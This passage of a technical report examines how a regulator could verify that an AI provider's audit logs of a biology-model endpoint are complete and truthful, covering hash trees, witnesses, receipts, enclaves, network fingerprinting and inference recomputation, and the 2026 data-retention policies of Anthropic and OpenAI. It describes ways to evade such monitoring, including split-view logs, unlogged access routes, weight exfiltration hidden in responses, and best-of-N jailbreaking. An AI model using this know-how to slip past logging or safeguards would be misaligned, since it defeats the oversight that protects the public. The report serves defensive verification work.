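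Independent organisations called witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness remembers the last log head it signed. When the provider sends a new head, the witness requires a growth proof from the old head to the new one, and countersigns only if the proof is valid. The regulator ignores any head without enough countersignatures.

Requiring more witnesses to sign each head makes a split view harder to create. If three of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting heads need six signatures, so at least one witness must sign both. One dishonest witness is therefore enough for a split view. If four must sign, the conflicting heads need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must cheat. However, the provider then can't issue a valid head when two witnesses are offline.

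A witness never sees the records, so a university or a foreign regulator could serve as one without learning anything about the customers' research. But this also means a witness can't tell whether the records are true.

### How web certificates got there first

Certificate Transparency is the best-known working example of a public hash tree. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate from a certification authority stating that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. An authority that makes a mistake or is taken over by an intruder might issue a certificate for the bank to an impostor. Certificate Transparency's public logs let the bank discover such a certificate, but do not prevent it from being issued.

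The authority submits each certificate to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits it to adding the certificate to its tree within a fixed time. Anyone can download the entries, so the bank can watch for certificates it never requested. Anyone who has seen a signed timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence that the log broke its commitment.

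Certificate authorities had little reason of their own to publish their mistakes. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to eventually refuse certificates that do not appear in a log, which would effectively force the authorities to submit all of them. Chrome and Safari have enforced a version of this rule since 2018. A certificate kept out of the logs now fails in those browsers, whether or not anyone notices the omission.

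Even so, the specification states that a log's operator could show different versions of the log to different users, so users have to trust each operator not to do this. It does not define a remedy, leaving that to other work. Newer designs for certificate logs address the problem by adding countersignatures from outside parties.

The biology endpoint would lack some of the conditions that made this succeed. Certificates are public, so thousands of website owners can look for entries that concern them. Calls to the endpoint are confidential, and perhaps only the regulator and an auditor would read the records. Certification authorities also submit certificates to logs that other organisations may run, whereas the biology provider would write its own log. Nor does the provider have to meet browsers' requirements. The nearest equivalent would be for the customer's software to reject any response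 that arrives without a receipt. This would work only if customers wanted the log to be complete, and a customer with a secret arrangement would not want that.

### Hashing the conversations without revealing them

The log records hold hashes of the prompts and responses instead of the text. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) notes that a hash does not keep a value confidential if there are only a few possibilities. If the log held a plain hash of each researcher's name, someone with a staff list of 20,000 people could hash every name in well under a second and look for matches.

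The random number that the software adds before hashing, known as a salt, prevents this:

c = H(salt ‖ text)

With a 256-bit salt, an outsider who guesses the right text can't confirm it without also guessing the salt, which is practically impossible. The provider stores the salt with the conversation, outside the log. When the regulator asks about a call, the provider hands over the text and the salt, and the regulator checks that they produce the hash in the record. The provider can't substitute a milder conversation, because it would have to find another salt and text with the same hash.

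Each text needs its own salt. If the whole log used one salt, identical prompts would have identical hashes, and a reader could see that two rival drug companies had asked the same question. A record's length can also reveal information. Kao warns that in a medical system an unusually large record may indicate a scan or a long clinical note, and proposes making all records the same size.

If the provider later deletes a conversation and its salt, the hash stays in the tree and all the proofs still work. A later section covers whether this deletion satisfies a legal duty to erase personal data.

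### Writing the record before releasing the response

A crash can leave a gap in the log even if the provider is honest. Suppose the endpoint sends a response to the customer and writes the record a moment later. If the power fails in between, the customer has the response but the log has no record of the call. If the endpoint writes the record first, the worst outcome is a record of a response that never arrived. A regulator should prefer that error, because the provider can explain an extra record but can't easily reconstruct a missing one.

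A log entry should count as written only once it is on the disk. When a program saves data, the operating system usually holds them in memory before putting them on the disk. A power failure during that time destroys the data, even though the save appeared to succeed. To be sure the data are on the disk, the program has to request a synchronisation and wait until the disk confirms it.

Beshane measured what the waiting costs. RuntimeGuard-AI, Beshane's prototype, decides whether an AI request complies with a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt states whether the record had reached the disk when the software issued it. An earlier version logged in the background and came with performance claims that the released code didn't reproduce, so Beshane rebuilt it. These are the new version's results on an Apple M4 Pro with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

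| What happens before the reply | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Record written to memory, receipt signed | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Record synchronised to disk, receipt signed | 16 ms | about 242 |

Increasing the number of threads to eight left synchronised throughput at about 243 requests a second and doubled the median delay to 32 milliseconds, because each request has to wait for the single lock that keeps the records in order.

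This overhead seems acceptable for the biology endpoint. Even at ten times its average rate, the endpoint would handle about 116 calls a second, and people who wait several seconds for a model's response won't notice another 16 milliseconds. An endpoint with thousands of calls a second would have to synchronise records in batches or split the log into several. Beshane tested one computer with a simple text-matching policy and no model attached, so a real service would need its own measurements.

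When a model sends its response a few words at a time, the provider cannot hash the complete response before the first word goes out. The provider could write an opening record with the prompt's hash before sending anything, and a closing record with the response's hash at the end. After a crash, an opening record without a closing one would mark the interrupted call.

When RuntimeGuard-AI restarts, it removes the last record if a crash cut it off partway, but it will not run if any complete record is damaged. It also checks that the record numbers run from zero without a gap. In the test, recovering 100,000 records took just under a second. If a write fails during normal operation, the system stops rather than continuing with a record missing. A customer whose connection dropped can send the same request again and get the original decision and receipt without creating a second record.

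These rules do not protect against an operator who restores last week's copy of the whole log. The old copy has no gaps and passes every check on restart. An outside party can detect the missing week only if they hold a later log head or a receipt from those days. Beshane also builds signed trees over the stored records, which took 97 milliseconds for 100,000 records, but says that the signer could still fork the history without an outside witness.

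### Whether a blockchain adds anything

Bindschaedler and colleagues store their log's hashes on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can rewrite it. Each entry contains a 32-byte hash and a link to the previous entry, but no content from the log. Based on 100 transactions on a test network and an assumed price of $2,500 per unit of Ethereum's currency, they estimate that each entry would cost about $6.90 on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Publishing the biology endpoint's log head every hour would then cost about $165 a day on Ethereum or 6 cents on the cheaper network.

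Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that with a public blockchain, the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. If one company's AI agent gives a task to another company's agent and something goes wrong, each company may distrust the other's records and any timestamping service the other picked. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that write-once storage and a hash chain are enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They did not test these alternatives against the blockchain.

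A regulator can require the provider to use particular witnesses, so it doesn't need a system that works without prior agreement. Witnesses also check a growth proof before they sign, whereas this blockchain design accepts any hash the provider submits. The provider could publish two histories from two accounts unless everyone knew which account was official. A blockchain adds very little for a single regulator, but it might be useful as an additional place to publish log heads, particularly if regulators in several countries don't trust one another's witnesses.

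## How a regulator can tell that nothing was left out

Suppose the biology provider has a 401st customer that never went through approval. Its 2,000 calls a day reach the model by a second route, which the engineers never connected to the logging software. The provider's hash tree therefore covers only the million daily records from the 400 approved customers, but it still verifies without error. Every inclusion proof and growth proof works, the witnesses countersign every log head, and the record numbers have no gaps because the software numbers only the calls it receives.

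To find missing calls, a regulator has to compare the log with evidence from outside it. Later sections describe the same problem with bank staff who did business over unrecorded messaging apps and with FBI searches that nobody counted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared work follows the rules from checking that there is no undeclared work, which could take place in data centres that inspectors know about or in hidden ones. The paper is about agreements between rival states, but the distinction also applies to a single endpoint. The provider declares a call by logging it, so the 401st customer's unlogged calls are undeclared work.

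### Undeclared test calls

The regulator can make calls of its own and check that they turn up in the log. It would:

1. send an ordinary request from an account that the provider doesn't know is a test, and keep the time, prompt and response;
2. wait until the witnesses have countersigned a log head covering that time;
3. download the day's metadata and look for the call.

The wait stops the provider from adding a missing record after somebody asks about it. The regulator downloads all of a day's metadata, about two gigabytes, to avoid revealing which accounts are tests.

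The arithmetic is the same as for testing refusals. If a fraction *f* of calls goes unlogged at random, *n* test calls include at least one unlogged call with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one call in 1,000 goes missing, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of finding a gap. Spread over a year, that is about eight tests a day, which would be hard to notice among the 2,500 calls a day that the average customer makes. Rarer omissions take proportionally more tests to find. If one call in 10,000 goes missing, the same chance requires about 30,000 tests.

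The formula assumes that every call is equally likely to go missing, so it doesn't apply when a provider leaves one chosen customer out of the log. Test calls have no chance of exposing the missing 401st customer, because they come from other accounts and the provider logs all of those. The formula would wrongly give 3,000 tests a better than 99% chance, since that customer accounts for about 0.2% of all calls. Test calls can still catch logging software that drops entries on a busy day.

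Test calls also fail if the provider can recognise the tester. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) use test calls to catch a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model than the one it sells. Their auditor poses as an ordinary customer and demands proof only after receiving the response. They calculate that about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of detection, even if the proof exposes only 1% of dishonest responses. But they assume that the provider cannot tell the auditor from other customers, and that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. That rate is plausible for a company trying to save money, since occasional cheating saves little. A company hiding one customer may cheat far less. If it cheated on a random 0.2% of requests, 3,000 requests would give only about a 6% chance of detection.

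Posing as a customer would be especially hard at the biology endpoint, because the provider vets every organisation. The regulator would probably do better to borrow accounts from existing customers, such as university laboratories willing to send a few extra requests and keep them secret.

### Receipts from customers

Receipts let customers check the log, much as signed timestamps do for certificate logs. The provider sends a signed receipt with each response, promising to include the call in the log by the next hourly log head. The customer's software can later request an inclusion proof to check that the call was logged.

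Customers don't need to check every receipt. If they check a random 1%, the chance of catching a provider that omits *m* calls is 1 − 0.99ᵐ, which reaches 95% at about 300 omissions. A provider that stopped logging an average customer's calls would omit 300 in under three hours. Across the whole endpoint, customers would make 10,000 checks a day, and the proofs would total about 6.4 megabytes.

Receipts improve on test calls because they cover real traffic. Any customer might check any call, so the provider cannot keep complete logs only for the accounts it suspects are tests. But the check works only if customers want their calls in the log. The 401st customer does not, so it would throw away its receipts or agree not to receive them. The provider's own staff could do the same.

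If a receipt includes hashes of the prompt and response, the customer can also detect a false record of either text by hashing their own copies and comparing the results. The customer cannot check the classifier's score or the reviewer's name, which only the provider sees.

Guo and colleagues built a server that sends each response with a hash of the internal scores from which the model chose its words, so the provider can't change its account of the computation later. Recording and hashing these scores reduced the server's throughput by 1% or less. The hash is close to a receipt, but the provider would still need to include a signature and a promise to log the call, which should add very little overhead.

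### Bills, network traffic and processor time

A hidden customer probably pays, and it certainly sends data and uses processors. The regulator can compare the log with each of these.

The regulator could most easily start with bills. All four providers in Ansari's survey count the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in each call. They return the count to the customer, charge for it and keep it. The regulator could add up each customer's tokens in the log, compare the totals with the invoices, and compare the invoices with payments into the provider's bank account. If the 401st customer paid for its calls, the provider would have income without matching records. Ansari expects providers could soon comply with a rule requiring these counts.

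However, the provider could give the customer free access or hide the price in a consultancy contract, and its own staff's calls may produce no invoice. The provider also supplies the token counts, which customers can't fully check. Guo and colleagues point out that some providers charge for the model's intermediate reasoning but do not show it to the customer. A bank statement is better evidence than an invoice because the provider did not write it.

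Network traffic is harder to disguise, since every response has to leave the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every data line between the AI computers and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator has to keep the data. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator must hand over the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspector.

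Much of the design deals with cheating by either side. An operator could smuggle out information in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers, so the device changes the timing and rewrites those parts. An inspector could try to get more than hashes, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side chose.

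At the biology endpoint, the 401st customer's responses would produce hashes that match no log record. The provider would need a false explanation for them, for example that they came from a chatbot in the same building. To test that claim, the regulator would have to run the chatbot on the same prompts, using the methods described below. The operator would also need a lot of storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that sending a response one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. At a million calls a day, with responses averaging 600 tokens, the packaging alone would take up 120 gigabytes a day.

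Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification but not a working device. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also depends on physical monitoring of the building, so that nobody can bypass the device with another line. It stops the results of hidden computation from being exported, but not the computation itself.

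For the third comparison, a regulator could in principle estimate how much processor time the logged calls needed and compare it with the time the processors were used. If the estimate were accurate to within 5%, the provider could leave 50,000 of its million daily calls out of the log without exceeding the margin, so the comparison could miss the 401st customer, who makes only 2,000. It is better suited to finding a large secret project, such as training another model.

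Electrical measurements could show what kind of work a chip is doing as well as how much. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether inspectors can detect undeclared work on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, from the current it draws. The inspectors first record the current during each declared activity: reading prompts, generating responses and idling. The check missed none of 188 test episodes when the set of recordings was complete, but with one incomplete set it missed all 188 and gave no sign that anything was wrong. In that case, the inspectors had modelled normal behaviour on response generation alone but used idle periods as well to set the alarm threshold. Idling looked so unlike the model that the threshold was apparently too high to catch anything. This can happen without anyone cheating, so a regulator using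 such a check should regularly run undeclared work on purpose to see whether the alarm goes off.

### Enclaves that hold back the response

The checks so far look for missing records after the event. An enclave could instead withhold each response until that response's record is in the log.

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system called CORDE that works in nearly this way. It runs the model in one enclave and the log in another. Data from a user's conversation stay inside the first enclave unless the software needs to send something to the provider or to an outside service, such as a search engine. Then the software:

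1. writes a record of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason;
2. sends the record to the log's enclave;
3. waits for confirmation that the record is in the log;
4. releases the data.

The data stay where they are unless the log's enclave confirms the record. In a test on tasks that required frequent use of other software, the records added 0.44% to the time taken. That figure excludes the overhead of the enclave itself, because the system ran in one both with and without the records. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of about 20% overhead for running a model in an enclave on the same type of chip, Nvidia's H100.

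CORDE also deals with a version of the split-view attack, in which a provider runs two copies of the log's enclave, sends the records to one and shows the reader the other. Both copies would pass attestation, since both run the right code. In CORDE, each log creates its own secret key when it starts, and the model's enclave reports which log it is tied to. The reader then checks that the records carry that log's signature.

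A regulator would have to change what CORDE records. Shiina and colleagues want to protect users from the provider, so the system does not record encrypted replies to the user, but the biology regulator cares most about those replies. The same steps should work if the software treats each reply as a disclosure, though the published tests do not cover this. The regulator's experts would also have to check that no data can leave by another path.

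The most serious weakness is still that the provider could bypass the enclave by running a second copy of the model on ordinary computers. A partial remedy is to encrypt the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) so that only approved enclaves can decrypt them. But the provider trained the model and may have kept an unencrypted copy.

To prevent that, the protection would have to start during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. This processor could encrypt the weights before they leave the case, and it would wipe its secret keys if someone tried to open the case. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say that several technical problems remain.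 Even then, the cases would control only the chips inside them, and a company with enough other chips could run the model elsewhere.

### Whether the logged response is the real one

A log can have a record of every call and still be wrong about what happened. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheat in which the log contains the response the model would have given, while the customer receives something else. At the biology endpoint, the provider could log a refusal from model 3.2 and send the customer an answer from a version without safeguards. To detect this, a regulator would need evidence of what the customer received, such as a receipt, a test call or a hash from the network device.

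If the customer did receive the logged response, the regulator still needs to know whether the stated model produced it. The regulator could run that model again on the logged prompt and compare the responses, but the same model can produce a different response because of randomness in word selection and rounding differences in the computation.

The randomness is fairly easy to reproduce. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. In a common method, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same series. Suppose tokens A and B have scores of 5.0 and 4.8, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the software picks B. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice. The record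 must therefore include the seed, which is missing from the example in the earlier table, and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions the provider added.

Rounding is more troublesome. A chip adds up millions of numbers, rounding as it goes, and the result depends slightly on the order in which it adds them. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when two tokens have very close scores, and then the rest of the response may change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and gave 80 different responses.

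#### Allowing for small differences

DiFR measures how far each logged token is from the one the checker would have picked. If the log had A in the example above, the gap would be 5.4 − 5.1 = 0.3. A tiny gap probably comes from rounding, while many large gaps suggest a different model or different settings. The checker feeds in the whole logged response at once instead of generating it again token by token, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

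Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To simulate a dishonest provider, they stored the weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly worse. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish this provider from an honest one almost perfectly. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens. When the checker had to allow for several types of chip, the simplest version of the method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in the largest model.

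Providers have their own reason to run this check, as it could help them find bugs. Karvonen and colleagues mention one in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

An outsider can already use DiFR on an open model by turning the randomness off and comparing the provider's responses with those from its own copy of the model. But a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for these requests, since few ordinary customers would send them. An outsider can't do this check on a closed model like the biology provider's, because it doesn't have the weights.

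#### Reproducing the rounding exactly

Allowing for small differences gives a cheat some room to hide. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that the checker can often do without this allowance. Cankaya, who also led the work on the network device, found that the rounding is repeatable if the checker knows:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format used;
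- how the provider divided the work among chips;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chip was processing together at each step.

The exception was some software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. In one test it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in a component of a small open model. The program does not yet support models that send each token to a few specialised parts, as most of the largest models do, although repeated runs of several such models on real chips gave identical results.

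The checker needs to recheck only a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of all records are false, rechecking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, by the same formula as for test calls. Cankaya's estimates imply that about 30 high-end server processors could recheck 3,200 typical calls in a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token.

This method might also reveal some unlogged calls. If the provider processes eight requests together but logs only seven, the recorded batch size will be wrong and the recomputed numbers might not match. But Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results. The provider could also avoid detection by processing the unlogged calls separately or, unless the regulator prohibited it, by using software whose rounding does not depend on batch size.

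#### Checking a model without seeing it

The biology provider will not want to give its weights to a regulator, and extra copies of a dangerous model are a risk. Two designs let the provider keep its weights.

In Guo and colleagues' system, the provider publishes a hash of the model before it starts serving customers. When the auditor challenges a response, an enclave at the provider recomputes that response at high precision and reports how far the model's scores differ from the ones the provider committed to. The check flagged between 42% and 99% of challenged responses when a smaller model had replaced a large one, depending on the model and the questions. It flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% when the model's numbers were stored in 8 bits instead of 16, so the auditor would need many challenges to detect that change. The recomputation took 400 to 900 times as long as the original response. A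 five-second response would take between half an hour and 75 minutes to check, which is acceptable for a few thousand samples but not for every call.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks the model in pieces. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and AFTUNE groups them into blocks. The provider hashes the numbers that pass from one block to the next and gives the hashes to the customer. Later the customer picks a block, and an enclave recomputes only that block. The enclave never has to hold the whole model, and the customer sees only the result of the check. If the provider tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random would catch the tampering about 65% of the time. If the provider replaced the entire model, checking almost any block would reveal it.

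Jin et al. found that AFTUNE does not work well for responses computed with 16-bit numbers, because the rounding differences are large enough to hide an attack. With 32-bit numbers the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, but each number takes twice the memory. This is an obstacle because Guo et al. and Karvonen et al. both treat 16 bits as the normal setting. Cankaya's method might remove this obstacle if the imitation of the chip could fit inside the enclave, but nobody seems to have tried.

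The biology provider's safeguards include a classifier as well as the model. These papers focus on language models, but a classifier should be easier to check because it gives a score and makes no random choices. The regulator could have an enclave run classifier 7.1 on the logged draft and see whether it gives 0.91 again. This check would require the draft itself, which the provider may not have kept if the customer received a refusal instead.

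#### What recomputation takes for granted

Recomputation checks the records it is given. Rinberg and colleagues state this openly in their work on stolen weights, where the danger is an intruder who hides pieces of the model in ordinary-looking responses. They assume that:

- the log holds every input, output and seed, in tamper-evident form;
- nobody can predict or influence which records the checker will pick;
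- the computer that does the checking is honest;
- no response can leave the data centre without a matching request.

With these in place, a regulator who checks 460 randomly sampled responses has a 99% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of responses. Rinberg and colleagues say that an attacker who could send out unlogged responses would escape detection.

Their assumptions are reasonable for a company defending itself against an intruder who controls the machines that run the model but not the ones that keep the log. The biology provider controls both, so a regulator using their method would have to establish each assumption separately. The regulator could draw the samples itself, after the witnesses have signed the log head. For the rule about matching requests, it would need something like the network device or an enclave that all responses must pass through.

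### What a regulator could use now

| Check | What it needs | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test calls | Accounts the provider can't recognise | Usable now |
| Comparison with bills | Invoices and bank records | Usable now |
| Receipts | New software for provider and customers | No new hardware needed |
| Recomputation by the regulator | Weights, seeds and details of chips and software | Usable now for open models; closed models need access to weights |
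| Recomputation in the provider's enclave | Hashes of intermediate values for each call | Prototypes |
| Enclave that holds back responses | Suitable chips and a rebuilt service | Chips on sale; prototype for a related purpose |
| Hashing of network traffic | New device and a monitored building | Design only |
| Measurement of electrical current | Sensors and complete reference recordings | Research |
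| Tamper-proof cases for chips | New hardware | Research |

The table leaves out the people who work for the provider. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and two rely on separate devices that monitor network traffic or power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They consider these three human layers the closest to ready because they require little new technology, whereas parties could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

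The 401st customer is known to whoever built the second route, whoever agreed the terms, and the customer's own staff who use the model every day. The regulator could ask the engineers, separately and under a legal duty to answer truthfully, to list every route to the model, then compare their lists with one another and with the network settings. Together with the bank records, this seems more likely to reveal the customer than any number of test calls, and the regulator could do it without waiting for new hardware.

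## Who keeps the conversations, and how they can be checked unread

Even a complete log of the biology endpoint would contain only hashes of the prompts and responses. A regulator looking for dangerous requests that the classifier missed needs the conversations, or a reliable way to have them checked. Whether anyone still has them depends on the contract between the provider and the customer. Many businesses with sensitive data insist on zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing a call. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite positions on whether they could still offer this for their most capable models.

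### Why providers want to keep conversations

Some misuse is visible only across several calls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in another they ask about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Either question could come from the company's own security staff, but together they may point to a planned attack.

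Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Metadata would expose an attacker who collected 299 refusals on one account in an hour. If the attacker used 30 accounts, each would have only about ten refusals. To connect the accounts, software has to detect that their prompts are similar, which the log's salted hashes are designed to hide. The provider therefore needs to keep the text, or something derived from it, long enough to compare the prompts. Criminals also steal customers' login credentials, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says these thefts are hard to detect without monitoring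 traffic for abnormal behaviour.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "Covered Models", its term for models capable enough to create elevated risk if misused. Fable is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, even when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It then deletes them automatically, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them.

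Anthropic holds the conversation data and can decrypt it. Its automated systems scan the conversations for harmful content. According to Anthropic, none of its staff can read them by default, but a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones through a controlled process. The company says it logs this access. It can keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

A regulator could use the access log to check whether reviews took place. Suppose the biology provider's review records show that Reviewer 17 closed 200 flags on Tuesday. If the access log shows that nobody opened those conversations, the reviews are false. Both logs belong to the provider, so the witnesses should countersign both. A script that enters fake reviews would then also have to open each conversation, and a regulator would be able to detect it from the access times unless someone had made them look realistic.

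Thirty days is short for an inspection, however. If a regulator asked for a sample at the end of each quarter, the provider would already have deleted about two-thirds of the quarter's conversations. The regulator would have to draw its sample at least once a month and order the provider to preserve the conversations in it.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but considered retention essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

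The customers' objections were mostly about their own obligations. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its clients and amend their contracts. Many firms also have to follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers were not among those allowed. Eight members of a risk group for large US banks worked with Anthropic on conditions they could accept. Scott DePasquale, the group's chief executive, said these included "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

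### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI responded on 19 August, before Anthropic had changed its rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related calls without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The post did not name Anthropic but mentioned "some recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

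The preview described two versions. In one, customers with zero data retention store the conversations on infrastructure they control. In the other, OpenAI stores the conversations but encrypts them with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff have no copy of. In both, automated systems examine the conversations. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates the alert and may show OpenAI the conversation, for example to appeal a decision.

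Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse so that its staff can examine them, because US law requires the company to report apparent cases.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He thought OpenAI's design was feasible but would be hard to verify, and noted that it does not produce a forensic record, which OpenAI had not claimed it would. For a regulator, an alert marked "biology, severe" is very weak evidence once the conversation behind it is gone.

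The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that, until OpenAI published the technical details, outsiders could not check its central claim that the system traces patterns without any employee reading the text.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working on it with customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

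The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive biological or cyber capabilities. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them, so no Anthropic employee has to. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer could store its own data but let Anthropic's staff review flags.

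The Stack reported that customers' own retention policies would determine how long they keep the data, while others reported the same 30-day minimum as before. If the customer sets the period, a regulator could find that one laboratory keeps conversations for a year and another for a week.

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's stolen credentials, the bank's security team is probably best placed to recognise it. But if a laboratory's management is responsible for the misuse, the flags go to the people under suspicion. OpenAI's design is somewhat better in this case because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can cut off the account, though it still can't see what the laboratory asked unless the laboratory chooses to show it.

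### What customers could use by late 2026

OpenAI's promised white paper is dated 22 September, according to the reference list in Shiina and colleagues' work on CORDE, the disclosure system described in the previous section. A week later, at its developer conference, OpenAI announced "OpenAI Private Intelligence". 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, describes it as safety review without stored content, with the option to keep the model's processing private too.

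OpenAI's developer documentation now offers zero data retention with Private Safety Processing to approved customers who set up their own storage. It also describes two fallbacks, which OpenAI can impose on particular customers for particular models after written notice:

- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps conversations in encrypted form on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. It may keep only flagged content and a sample of other requests.
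- Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. It reserves this for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Private Retention and Safety Retention each have a drawback for a regulator. Private Retention may not include calls that a classifier wrongly failed to flag, unless they happen to be in the sample. Safety Retention lets a person read the evidence, but a dishonest customer learns from the notice that OpenAI is about to start keeping it.

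Anthropic seems to be further behind. Its list of Covered Models includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it designated on 9 November, but the same page still says Enterprise Frontier Safeguards "will roll out in phases beginning in Fall 2026". Meanwhile, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still screen this traffic, but for now some of the customers with the most sensitive work are exempt from the retention that Anthropic called essential in August. The offer does not mention the Mythos models.

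### Analysis inside an enclave

An automated system can't examine encrypted conversations until something decrypts them. If this happens on one of the provider's ordinary servers, an employee who controls the server could copy the text, whatever the contract says. An enclave offers better protection. For the biology endpoint, it could work like this:

1. The customer's software checks the enclave's attestation and sends the decryption key only if the enclave is running approved code.
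2. The enclave decrypts the last 30 days of conversations and runs the classifier on them together.
3. It sends out the category and severity of any alert.
4. It erases the decrypted text.

A regulator could choose a second classifier and have the enclave run it and report how often it disagrees with the provider's. This would help find calls that the provider's classifier missed, since running the same classifier again would repeat its mistakes. If a random sample of 10,000 unflagged calls produced 30 disagreements, the regulator could ask about those 30 instead of all 10,000.

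The customer and the regulator have to approve every change to the code. An update from classifier 7.1 to 7.2, for example, would change the program's hash and lock the enclave out until they had accepted the new version. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges. Appeals are difficult because a customer who disputes an alert may have to reveal the text that the system was built to hide.

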